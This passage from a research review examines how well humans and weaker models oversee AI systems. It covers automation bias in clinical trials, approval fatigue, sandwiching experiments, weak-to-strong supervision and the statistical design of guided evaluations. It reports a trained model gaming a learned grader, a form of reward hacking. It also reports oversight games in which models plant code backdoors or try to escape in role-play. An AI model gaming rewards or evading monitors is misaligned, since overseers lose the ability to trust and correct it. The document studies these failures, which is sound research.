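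There is also some evidence that doctors don't simply copy a model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, in which the researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether a chatbot had assisted with the consultation and did little better than chance. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it is little evidence of whether doctors catch the chatbot's errors. If the chatbot's assessments were mostly right, doctors who accepted them would write similar notes to doctors who worked alone.

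Checking also takes time, which a stand-in expert's score doesn't include. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing a model's draft replies than writing their own. If careful checking takes longer than doing the work, reviewers have a strong reason to check less carefully.

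### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem will get worse as people use agents more, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, users have to pursue a goal while also judging whether each action is safe, and agents produce plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. After many requests for permission, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

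The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less its operator practises the work, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when the system fails. Similarly, a programmer who stops writing code gradually loses the skill needed to review it. If developers then train new models on users' approvals, careless approvals will reward outputs that are easy to approve, such as confident summaries that leave out the difficult parts.

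The trials support the claim that human oversight is unreliable. Experts accepted wrong advice, and in the physician trial they did so despite training in critical evaluation. But experts did not accept all wrong advice. In the dermatology study, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they found no support for CORA's wrong one.

The evidence that oversight itself wears down people's ability is much weaker. Each physician in the trials saw only a handful of cases, so the trials couldn't measure a decline over months. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of skill loss, reports from programmers who find reviewing agents' code mind-numbing, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. But writing an essay with a model is different from supervising one, and a bored programmer may still catch errors. A direct test would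 measure how well the same reviewers catch known errors before and after several months of working with an agent.

A user who approves 95 percent of an agent's requests may be inattentive, or the agent may be right 95 percent of the time, so approval rates alone don't show how well people verify output. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations plant known errors, or "canaries", in agents' output and record whether reviewers catch them. Changes in the share of planted errors that reviewers approve would show whether they are getting better or worse. They also suggest tracking whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, though they acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

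Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts and needs authorisation. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues also partly accept the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but they argue that tools can't replace breaks, training and enough time for the work. Experiments can measure how far tools help.

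### Making checks shorter and more meaningful

One approach is to change what the reviewer has to judge. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues tested this at Brown University with a tool called PICK. It works with formal languages such as regular expressions, which are compact patterns that define which text a program accepts. For example, a regular expression for dates should accept 02/28/2026 and reject 02/30/2026. Even a short regular expression can be hard to read, so people who ask a model for one often can't tell whether it is right.

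PICK obtains several candidate expressions, typically four, and finds examples on which they disagree. The user says whether each example should be accepted. Each answer counts against every candidate that disagrees with it, and accepting an example also counts in favour of every candidate that accepts it. PICK removes a candidate after two votes against it and continues until one or none is left. If none is left, the user learns that no candidate fits or that the answers were inconsistent.

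One problem asked for an expression that accepts words of at least two letters, using only a and b, with a b in every even position. Of the 50 people who chose directly from the list of candidates, 19 picked an expression that accepts only words with an even number of letters. The word "aba" is enough to show the mistake, because it meets the description but the expression rejects it.

Prasad and colleagues ran the study with 50 participants in each of three conditions. They repeated it with access-control policies, which determine who may read or change a file. The table shows the share of participants who reached the right outcome.

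| Problem | Choose from the list | Judge examples, list visible | Judge examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

PICK helped most when the candidates were hardest to read. On the variable names and the technology policy, the differences were too small to rule out chance. Experience was not enough to do well without the tool. Of the 13 people in the first condition who regularly used regular expressions, none solved both the problem with a and b and the one with dates.

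Some of the improvement on dates may come from a tendency to reject too much. None of the four candidates was right, so participants succeeded by rejecting them all. In the study of access-control policies, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the others to reject every candidate, even though one was correct. Rejecting too much is still the safer mistake for users, because they are more likely to notice that they have no expression than that they have a subtly wrong one.

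Prasad and colleagues also tested PICK with linear temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of events. Participants, who were not assumed to know the language, reached the right formula in 56 percent of attempts. In two earlier studies, people trained in the language succeeded 43 and 44 percent of the time on the same problems. However, the trained people had to write a formula, while the PICK participants only had to judge examples. The PICK participants' advantage was clearest on one of the three problems.

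Even with PICK, 16 to 42 percent of participants got each regular-expression or policy problem wrong. The participants were crowdworkers with little reason to care about the result, so someone who needed the expression might do better. PICK also requires a language in which a program can calculate exactly where two candidates differ, and no such calculation exists for a medical diagnosis or a research plan.

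The results fit a broader finding in *Trusting the Tool*. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone, but otherwise they can increase it. PICK makes checking easy by turning a question about a whole expression into questions about single examples. TiCoder similarly had programmers approve or reject individual tests.

Where examples aren't available, a reviewer can form a judgement before seeing the model's. Clinicians and laypeople both deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation first, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Answering first is not enough by itself, since the physicians in the dermatology study did so and still gave up 35 percent of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. It also requires the reviewer to do the whole task, which removes much of the reason for using a model.

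Another option is to tell reviewers where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

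The warnings may work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, so there was no particular reason for other models to make the same ones. When a model makes an error by itself, other models may make it too, and the light would then be green even though the answer was wrong.

### What EU law asks of a human overseer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the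 system. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

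A proxy evaluation can provide evidence about some of these requirements. The tester can see whether an agent stops or reverses an action when a stand-in expert tells it to. The tester can also see whether a correct objection leads to a correct result, which matters because an override is of little use if the model repeats its mistake.

Simulated verification can't show whether a real person would have raised the same objection. That depends on whether the person understands the system, notices the anomaly and resists a convincing but wrong explanation. A language model playing the expert may also fail at these things, but its failures are not evidence about the people who will do the job. A simulation also can't assess the competence or training of particular employees, because none of them take part in it.

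The test is even less able to measure authority, because the tester programs the loop to act on a stand-in expert's rejections. Mitchell and colleagues note that a real overseer may have productivity targets that discourage careful checking, or may benefit from approving the output. They recommend giving oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from the approval and rewarding that person for doing it well, a staffing decision that changes to the model can't replace.

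## What can the proxy show about supervising models that outperform their supervisors?

The stand-in expert in a guided test usually has an answer key or is a stronger model than the one it reviews. A supervisor who knows less than the model has neither advantage. The earlier model, which is right on 30 percent of its tries and gets five of them, scores 83 percent with a perfect verifier. If the supervisor instead accepts 95 percent of correct outputs but also 80 percent of wrong ones, because the wrong ones look nearly as good, the score drops to 34 percent, close to the 30 percent it would get with no supervisor. A guided test with an answer key sets the false acceptance rate to zero, but that rate is the main unknown when the supervisor knows less than the model.

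Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising models that outperform their supervisors. It is hard to study because researchers can't tell whether the supervision worked unless someone can tell whether the model is right.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching. The model sits between two groups of people, one that knows less about the task than it does and one that knows more. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out the procedure:

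1. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model. They may question it, prompt it or train it further, but they may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have already written.
3. They stop when they are convinced that the model does the task well.
4. Only now do the experts come in. They assess the model's work and compare it with what the model achieves under their own supervision.
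5. The researchers improve the method of supervision and start again.

For example, people without medical training might try, without consulting a clinician or textbook, to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice. Doctors would then judge the result. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, so that people can rely on it when there is no expert to ask.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Participants could only chat with the model, an Anthropic assistant with 52 billion parameters, and existing answer keys replaced the experts at the end. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many school and professional subjects. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, so that nobody could read the whole story.

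| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result on its own. This gain closed roughly 40 percent of the gap to the experts on both tasks.

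The experiment was small, with results from four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant from each group who had outscored the model without help and so did not count as a non-expert. The participants saw the right answer after each question, an advantage that supervisors of a superior model would not have, although the participants' accuracy hardly improved as they went along. Their confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. When their combined vote on an MMLU question was as certain as the scale allowed, it was still wrong 19 percent of the time.

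People may also have beaten the model without evaluating its answers. Someone who knows the answers to 40 percent of the questions, and copies a model that is right on 60 percent of the rest, scores 76 percent. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the MMLU conversations and found that participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This fits the copying strategy, though the longer conversations may have been about harder questions. If the strategy explains much of people's gain over the model, that gain will shrink as models come to know everything their supervisors know.

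Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that participants were unlikely to answer correctly on their own, on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The 192 participants were right 55 percent of the time at first and 71 percent after talking to a GPT-3.5 model, which was right 75 percent of the time. In a second study, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers, again 75 percent correct, and spent about 20 minutes per question checking them online. They scored 74 percent, or 73 percent if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. In both studies, participants would have scored slightly higher by copying the model every time. The online research also made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

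In the first study, half of the participants read arguments for both possible answers before they talked to the model. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, but they did better where supervision mattered, on the questions that the model got wrong.

### What the score means when the expert comes last

In a sandwiching experiment, the expert stays out until the participants have finished, because a hint from the expert would spoil the experiment. A guided test is meant to study such hints, so the expert takes part during the work.

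A guided score of 90 percent therefore shows that the model can turn correct feedback into correct work, while the same score in a sandwiching experiment shows that people got correct work out of the model even though they couldn't reliably have recognised it without help. When the feedback is based on an answer key, a low score means that the model is weak at the task, uses feedback badly, or receives it in an unhelpful form. In a sandwiching experiment, a low score could also mean that the supervisor approved wrong work or objected to correct work.

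The full version of sandwiching includes a guided test, in which the experts supervise the model themselves to provide a reference point. Bowman and colleagues describe the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision. The guided score then shows how much good supervision could achieve, and the sandwiching score shows how much of that non-experts achieve.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, used what they call a sandwich protocol to test whether non-experts can get a model to write a professional specification for a website. Their method breaks the job into small decisions and asks the user, who can also answer "don't know" or "don't care", to choose or rank options. DeepSeek-R1 played the user in the main experiments. A language model scored each specification by the share of target requirements it met.

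With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, the method raised the score from 35.9 percent after ordinary dialogue to 55.4 percent, a relative gain of 54 percent. Ordinary dialogue is a weak baseline here, since a Gemini coding tool that asked the user nothing scored 46.4 percent. The method raised the score from 50.3 to 67.0 percent with GPT-5 and from 56.5 to 61.8 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

But the simulated non-expert had the target specification in its instructions, and the graders took their list of requirements from the same document. The simulated user therefore represented someone who knows what they want but struggles to put it into words. People who commission software do face this problem, and the method seems to help with it. The simulation doesn't cover users who can't tell whether the finished product is right, because the simulated user already had the specification.

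### A strong model in the expert's place

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies another version of the problem, in which experts can judge the work but have time for only a small part of it. A strong model stands in for the human expert and supervises a weaker one. The feedback trains the weaker model rather than steering a single answer, but the strong model has the same role as the stand-in expert in a guided test.

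In one setting, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for AI alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert scored a sample of the outputs and wrote detailed comments on them. A copy of the weaker model learned how to grade from these comments, and its grades served as the training reward. During training, the expert commented on new outputs and the grader was updated.

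Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using up to about 100,000 of them. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured what share of this improvement each of the other methods achieved with fewer expert scores.

| Source of the training reward | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader with basic instructions | 8% | 39% |
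| Weak grader with expert feedback in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert reviews | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Weak grader trained on expert feedback | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

A grader that learned only from the expert's numerical scores became useless within 200 training steps, because the model learned to raise its grades in ways the expert didn't value. A grader that learned only from the expert's written comments did as well as one that learned from both.

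These results are encouraging for an expert with good judgement and little time. They are much weaker evidence about a supervisor who is less capable than the model, because the experiment relied on the stronger model for two things that such a supervisor could not provide.

The first is knowing when to stop training. The work improved for a while as the model trained against the weak grader, then got worse by the expert's standard. Ye and Benton could see the turning point because they had Opus check the work at intervals. If the supervisor is the best judge available and the model has learned to exploit the supervisor's mistakes, the scores keep going up even when the work gets worse.

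The reported performance, like the reward, was Opus's opinion, so a flaw that Opus can't see would lower neither. That is tolerable when an 8-billion-parameter model writes the stories, since Opus probably notices most of its mistakes. But a model that outperforms its supervisor can make mistakes that the supervisor doesn't know enough to notice. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) identifies the dangerous case as one where the strong model becomes confidently wrong on exactly the examples in the weak supervisor's blind spots.

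Ye and Benton call their set-up a scaled-down analogy and say they study cases in which humans can still supervise. The MarkovSim experiments also used the stronger model as the supervisor, with Claude Opus 4.8 reviewing the work of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Repeating either study with the roles swapped, and with a still stronger judge or an answer key for the final score, would come closer to the case where a model outperforms its supervisor.

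### Widening the gap

Other researchers have had weaker models supervise stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. They measured ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points stronger than its overseer in general ability. The overseer could have help from a chain of intermediate models, each supervising a slightly stronger one.

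| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. Debate's much higher rate isn't really comparable with the other rows, because a judge who guesses between two debaters is right half the time in a single debate. The trend within each game is more informative. In debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In the code game, attackers gained more from extra ability than inspectors did, though mainly because they produced more working backdoors, not better-hidden ones. How fast oversight fails as the capability gap grows evidently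 depends heavily on the task.

In assisted critique, a strong model helps a weak supervisor judge answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger model answer programming problems or abstract visual puzzles, and a weaker model judge whether each answer was right. In one condition, the judge saw only the stronger model's defence of its answer. In the other, the same stronger model also acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. The judge's score, from 0 to 100, averages how well it identified right and wrong answers. The last column shows how the critic changed that score.

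| Stronger model | Judge | Solved by stronger model | Solved by judge | Change with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The critic helped most where the judge was furthest behind and in one pairing where the two were close, though simpler instructions halved the gain in that pairing to 7.3 points. In the three pairings that benefited, the false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. With a critic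 present, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in at most 31 percent of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, compared with at least 67 percent without one. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The critic could also give its own assessment, and nothing in the experiment rewarded it for misleading the judge. Still, the study tests whether help makes a weak supervisor accept fewer wrong answers, which guided tests with an answer key can't measure.

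A weaker model may not be a good substitute for a human supervisor. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while hearing from a single adviser who argued for one side didn't help. The model judges did not improve consistently. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent (a drop that could be due to chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

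The stronger model judges had less room to improve, since they already knew most of the answers. But they don't convincingly simulate a person who doesn't know the answers. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, it was right only 13 percent of the time before the debates and 8 percent after. A tester who used it to simulate misinformed people would have concluded that debate doesn't help them.

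### Is a ceiling useful?

Guided tests are useful because they show the most that oversight could achieve. If a model still fails when every objection is correct, a supervisor who raises fewer correct objections is unlikely to do better. Developers can therefore find a problem with the model before anyone pays for a study with people. If the model does well in the guided test, developers know that better supervision is worth working on.

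This argument holds as long as the feedback takes the same form. The score reached with an expert who gives only verdicts isn't a ceiling for what a model could reach with an expert who explains. Even having an answer key doesn't guarantee the best explanations, as the students in the Deep Interaction experiments showed. The score is therefore a ceiling for one form of feedback, not for human oversight in general.

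The objection is that the ceiling can be far above anything a real supervisor would reach, and that this gap is the whole problem. A reply to Cotra's proposal, in the discussion of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, argues that people who can't reliably evaluate results will get something that looks good without being good, because training rewards what looks good to them.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, develop this argument for AI systems that do safety research. They focus on tasks with no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. A model's errors may also be unlike a human colleague's. In their example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py",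 which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. A reviewer might never think to look for this mistake. Even if each result is correct, a reviewer may count several as independent confirmation when they all rest on the same assumption.

A stand-in with an answer key encounters none of this. Sandwiching doesn't fully escape the objection either, since it needs an expert who can score the result, and some of the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues may have no such expert. It can only test a method on tasks where somebody knows the answer, in the hope that the method also works on the others. That is weaker evidence than a direct test would give, but sandwiching does at least measure whether a supervisor without the answer can find the errors. A high guided score is no evidence on that point, but a low one is still a bad sign, because even a supervisor who found every error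 would have the same trouble getting the model to fix them.

### Where checking stays easy

For some tasks, the supervisor doesn't need to be as capable as the model. A large number can be very hard to factorise, but anyone with a calculator can check the proposed factors by multiplying them. Similarly, a model can write a proof in a formal language, and a small program can check that each step follows from the ones before it. Finding the proof may take more skill than any mathematician has, but the program checks it with the same fixed rules it applies to any other proof.

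The main objection to guided tests does not apply to such tasks, because the checker needs no answer key, just as the plan verifiers that Kambhampati defends need none. Ye and Benton note that supervision is relatively easy to scale wherever such a verifier exists. Bowkis and colleagues likewise call proofs and code for experiments "crisp" tasks, on which experts reliably agree about what is correct.

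Code only partly fits this category, because tests can accept a wrong program. Formal proofs have a similar but smaller problem, because someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. That check is usually far less work than following the proof.

Oversight depends on whether the supervisor can check an answer itself, or at least confirm what a more capable critic points out. It isn't enough that the stronger model finds checking easier than solving. In all five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the stronger model was better at judging answers than at producing them, yet its criticism helped the judge in only three. A supervisor can confirm a counterexample to a program just by running it, but often can't confirm an objection to a research plan, because judging the objection can take as much expertise as judging the plan.

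## How should such an evaluation be designed and reported?

A guided score depends on the model's ability, the number of tries, the expert's knowledge and how the expert conveys it. To separate these effects, a tester has to run the same tasks under several conditions, changing one factor at a time.

### Conditions to run on the same tasks

| Condition | Compare it with | What the difference shows |
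|---|---|---|
| Unguided: one attempt, no checking | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Unguided, with as many attempts and as much computation as a guided run | Unguided | The effect of extra effort alone |
| Verdict only | Unguided with equal effort | The value of knowing that an answer is wrong |
| Verdict with the location of the error | Verdict only | The value of not having to find the error |
| Full correction | Verdict with location | The value of receiving the right content |
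| Uninformative feedback in the same format | Real feedback | Whether the content of the feedback matters |
| Same expert with a weaker model | Same expert with the main model | How far the expert carries the result |
| Expert alone | Expert with the model | Whether the model adds anything |
| Real experts on a random subset | Stand-in on the same tasks | How well the stand-in predicts people |

The equal-effort condition needs a scoring rule because the model produces several answers without being told which is right. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks, and gave either a neutral acknowledgement or a verdict on correctness after each submission. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submission added 25.2 points with verdicts and 9.3 without.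 On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, it added 16.0 points with verdicts and 12.7 without. On the other three, verdicts made no significant difference to the success rate.

These figures count a task as solved if any submission was correct, but without verdicts a user couldn't tell which submission was correct. Scoring only the last submission lowered success on most of the benchmarks, especially on medical questions, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A tester should report both scores.

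Extra attempts can account for much of the improvement a model shows when it receives guidance. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as students and teachers in all 169 pairings, with up to ten attempts per problem. On olympiad mathematics, students gained 20.7 points with no comments, 24.7 with their own comments, and 36.9 with comments from the teacher that suited them best. The runs without comments still stopped at the first correct answer, so more than half of the largest gain required no feedback beyond a verdict on each attempt. Choosing the best teacher after seeing the results also slightly inflates the 36.9-point figure.

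An evaluation can extend the comparison with a weaker model by pairing every student with every teacher. When the teachers didn't have the answers, the choice of student explained 77 to 97 percent of the variation in gains, and the choice of teacher only 1 to 12 percent. In a smaller experiment with four Gemma models, giving the teacher the answer raised final accuracy on puzzles about unfamiliar languages from 19.5 to 46.3 percent, but it helped much less on the other tasks.

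Testers should report how often comments leak the solution, both per comment and per run. A model audit flagged at most 5 percent of comments as leaks, but a student can receive nine comments on one problem. If each comment has an independent 5 percent chance of a leak, about 37 percent of nine-comment runs will contain at least one.

The value of detailed feedback varies by task. In *GraphInstruct* (2026), a benchmark in which models generate graphs that meet given constraints, GPT-4o-mini had three rounds in every condition. Feedback with verdicts alone produced 75 percent of the total improvement over plain retrying, and two levels of added detail produced the rest.

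Uninformative feedback is harder to design, because it has to resemble the real feedback in everything except its content. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) asked two models to write tests that expose faulty programs. In later rounds, the models saw which faulty programs each of their earlier tests had caught. A placebo version of this feedback kept the format and the amount of information but shuffled which test had caught which program. On 138 tasks, real feedback beat the placebo by 2.0 points with one model and 0.3 with the other.

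Liang and colleagues had decided in advance how to interpret such small differences. They would call the two kinds of feedback equivalent only if the whole 95 percent interval lay between −2 and +2 points, and call real feedback superior only if the whole interval lay above +2. The intervals ran from 0.1 to 3.9 and from −1.4 to 2.03, so the researchers could conclude neither. Without this rule, they might have reported the 2.0-point difference as a success because its interval excludes zero.

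### Counting rescued and broken tasks

Suppose a model solves 80 of 200 tasks alone and 110 with guidance. Guidance rescues 40 tasks that the model had failed and breaks 10 that it had solved. Give each rescued task a score of +1, each broken task −1, and the other 150 tasks 0. The average is (40 − 10)/200 = 0.15, a gain of 15 percentage points. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the uncertainty from these differences:

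variance = (40 + 10)/200 − 0.15² = 0.2275

standard error = √(0.2275/200) = 0.034

95% interval = 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.034, or about 8 to 22 points

If the tester treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks, the interval would be 5 to 25 points. Pairing removes the uncertainty that comes from some tasks being harder than others.

McNemar's exact test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama, quickly checks whether chance could explain the gain. It ignores the 150 tasks with the same result and treats the other 50 as coin flips. Fifty flips of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 about once in 42,000 tries.

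The same gain can come with very different numbers of broken tasks. If guidance had rescued 85 tasks and broken 55, the gain would still be 15 points, but the interval would widen to between 4 and 26. The model would also fail more than two thirds of the tasks it previously solved, a serious problem for anyone who relied on it for them.

With one run per condition, as in HAS-Bench, some of these changes are due to chance. If the model's success rates on the 200 tasks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second unguided run would solve about 33 tasks that the first failed and fail about 33 that the first solved. The interval for the net gain already accounts for this variation, but the separate counts don't. The tester should therefore repeat the unguided condition and report the changes between its two runs beside the changes under guidance. Repeating runs also makes scores more precise.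 Miller calculates that, with the same spread of success rates, averaging two runs per task reduces the variance of a score by a third, and averaging four halves it.

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, but subproblems of one project, or questions about one document, tend to succeed or fail together. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on a reading benchmark with many questions per passage. If the 200 tasks consisted of 50 groups of four whose results always changed together, the interval for the gain would be about 2 to 28 points.

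Nine conditions allow 36 pairwise comparisons, and about two of them would look significant at the 5 percent level even if no condition had any effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends fitting one statistical model to all the scores and correcting for the number of comparisons. A simpler option is to name a few comparisons in advance and widen their intervals. With four comparisons, the interval in the example becomes about 7 to 23 points.

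The tester should also say which tasks the interval applies to. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval of 8 to 22 points describes the gain on the wider population of similar tasks, so it is wider than it would be for these 200 tasks alone.

### How sensitive is the result to the stand-in?

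In the earlier example, a model was right on 30 percent of its tries, and the stand-in accepted 95 percent of correct outputs and 20 percent of wrong ones, so 67 percent of the accepted outputs were correct. With the same model, 80 percent of the accepted outputs would be correct if the stand-in accepted 10 percent of wrong outputs, and 89 percent would be correct if it accepted 5 percent.

Checking the stand-in on a small sample rules out little of this range. If it accepts 4 of 40 outputs that the tester knows to be wrong, the 95 percent interval for its false acceptance rate is about 3 to 24 percent, and the accuracy of accepted outputs could be anywhere from 63 to 94 percent. If it accepts 40 of 400, the accuracy range narrows to about 75 to 85 percent. The tester should report results for the whole plausible range of false acceptance rates and repeat at least part of the evaluation with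 a different stand-in.

Evaluators should also check the answer key. Liang and colleagues first treated the output of a single accepted program as correct. Measured this way, a method that modified earlier tests caught 11.6 percentage points more faulty programs than a single attempt by the model. The gain fell to 2.1 points when they kept only the tests on which two other accepted programs agreed.

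### Which answers can go out without review?

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use expert evaluations to decide when an organisation can trust an automatic verifier's approval of a model's answer. In their system, a generator model answers a question, and a stronger verifier model scores the answer from 0 to 1 and comments on it. The generator can then revise its answer, for up to ten rounds. A release rule sets the score an answer must reach and the number of rounds allowed. If no answer reaches that score within those rounds, the question goes to a human expert.

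With three possible scores (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) and one to ten rounds, there are 30 candidate rules. The method chooses among them as follows:

1. For each pilot question, pick one of the three scores at random, and run the system until an answer reaches it or ten rounds have passed.
2. Have an expert judge each answer that reached its score. The judgement counts for every rule with that score that would have released the answer.
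3. For each rule, calculate how likely it would be to see so few errors if its true error rate were 5 percent, the most that the organisation tolerates.
4. Approve the rule if this probability is low enough. The cut-off allows for the number of rules, so that the chance of approving any rule with an error rate of 5 percent or more is at most 10 percent.
5. Use the approved rule that releases the most answers. If there is none, send every question to an expert.

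For a rule that allows all ten rounds, 88 evaluated answers without an error are enough for approval, or 128 with one error.

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports and set 1,000 of them aside for the final test. On the remaining questions, revision raised accuracy from 53.6 percent in the first round to 88.7 percent in the tenth, which was still too low to release every answer.

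With 1,000 expert evaluations, the method found an acceptable rule in only 3 of 30 repetitions. With 5,000, it succeeded in 29 of 30. The rule was the same in both cases, requiring the maximum score and allowing ten rounds. On the final test, it released 25 percent of the answers, and 1.2 percent of those were wrong. The average share of questions handled without an expert rose from 2.5 percent with 1,000 evaluations to 11.5 percent with 2,000, 17.5 percent with 3,000 and 24.2 percent with 5,000. Most of this increase came from approving the rule more often, since the rule itself did not release more answers as evaluations were added.

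The method needed so many evaluations partly because few of them tested the successful rule. Answers reached the lower scores more than three times as often as the maximum score, so at most about 130 of the first 1,000 evaluations could have counted towards that rule. An organisation that tested only strict rules might need far fewer evaluations.

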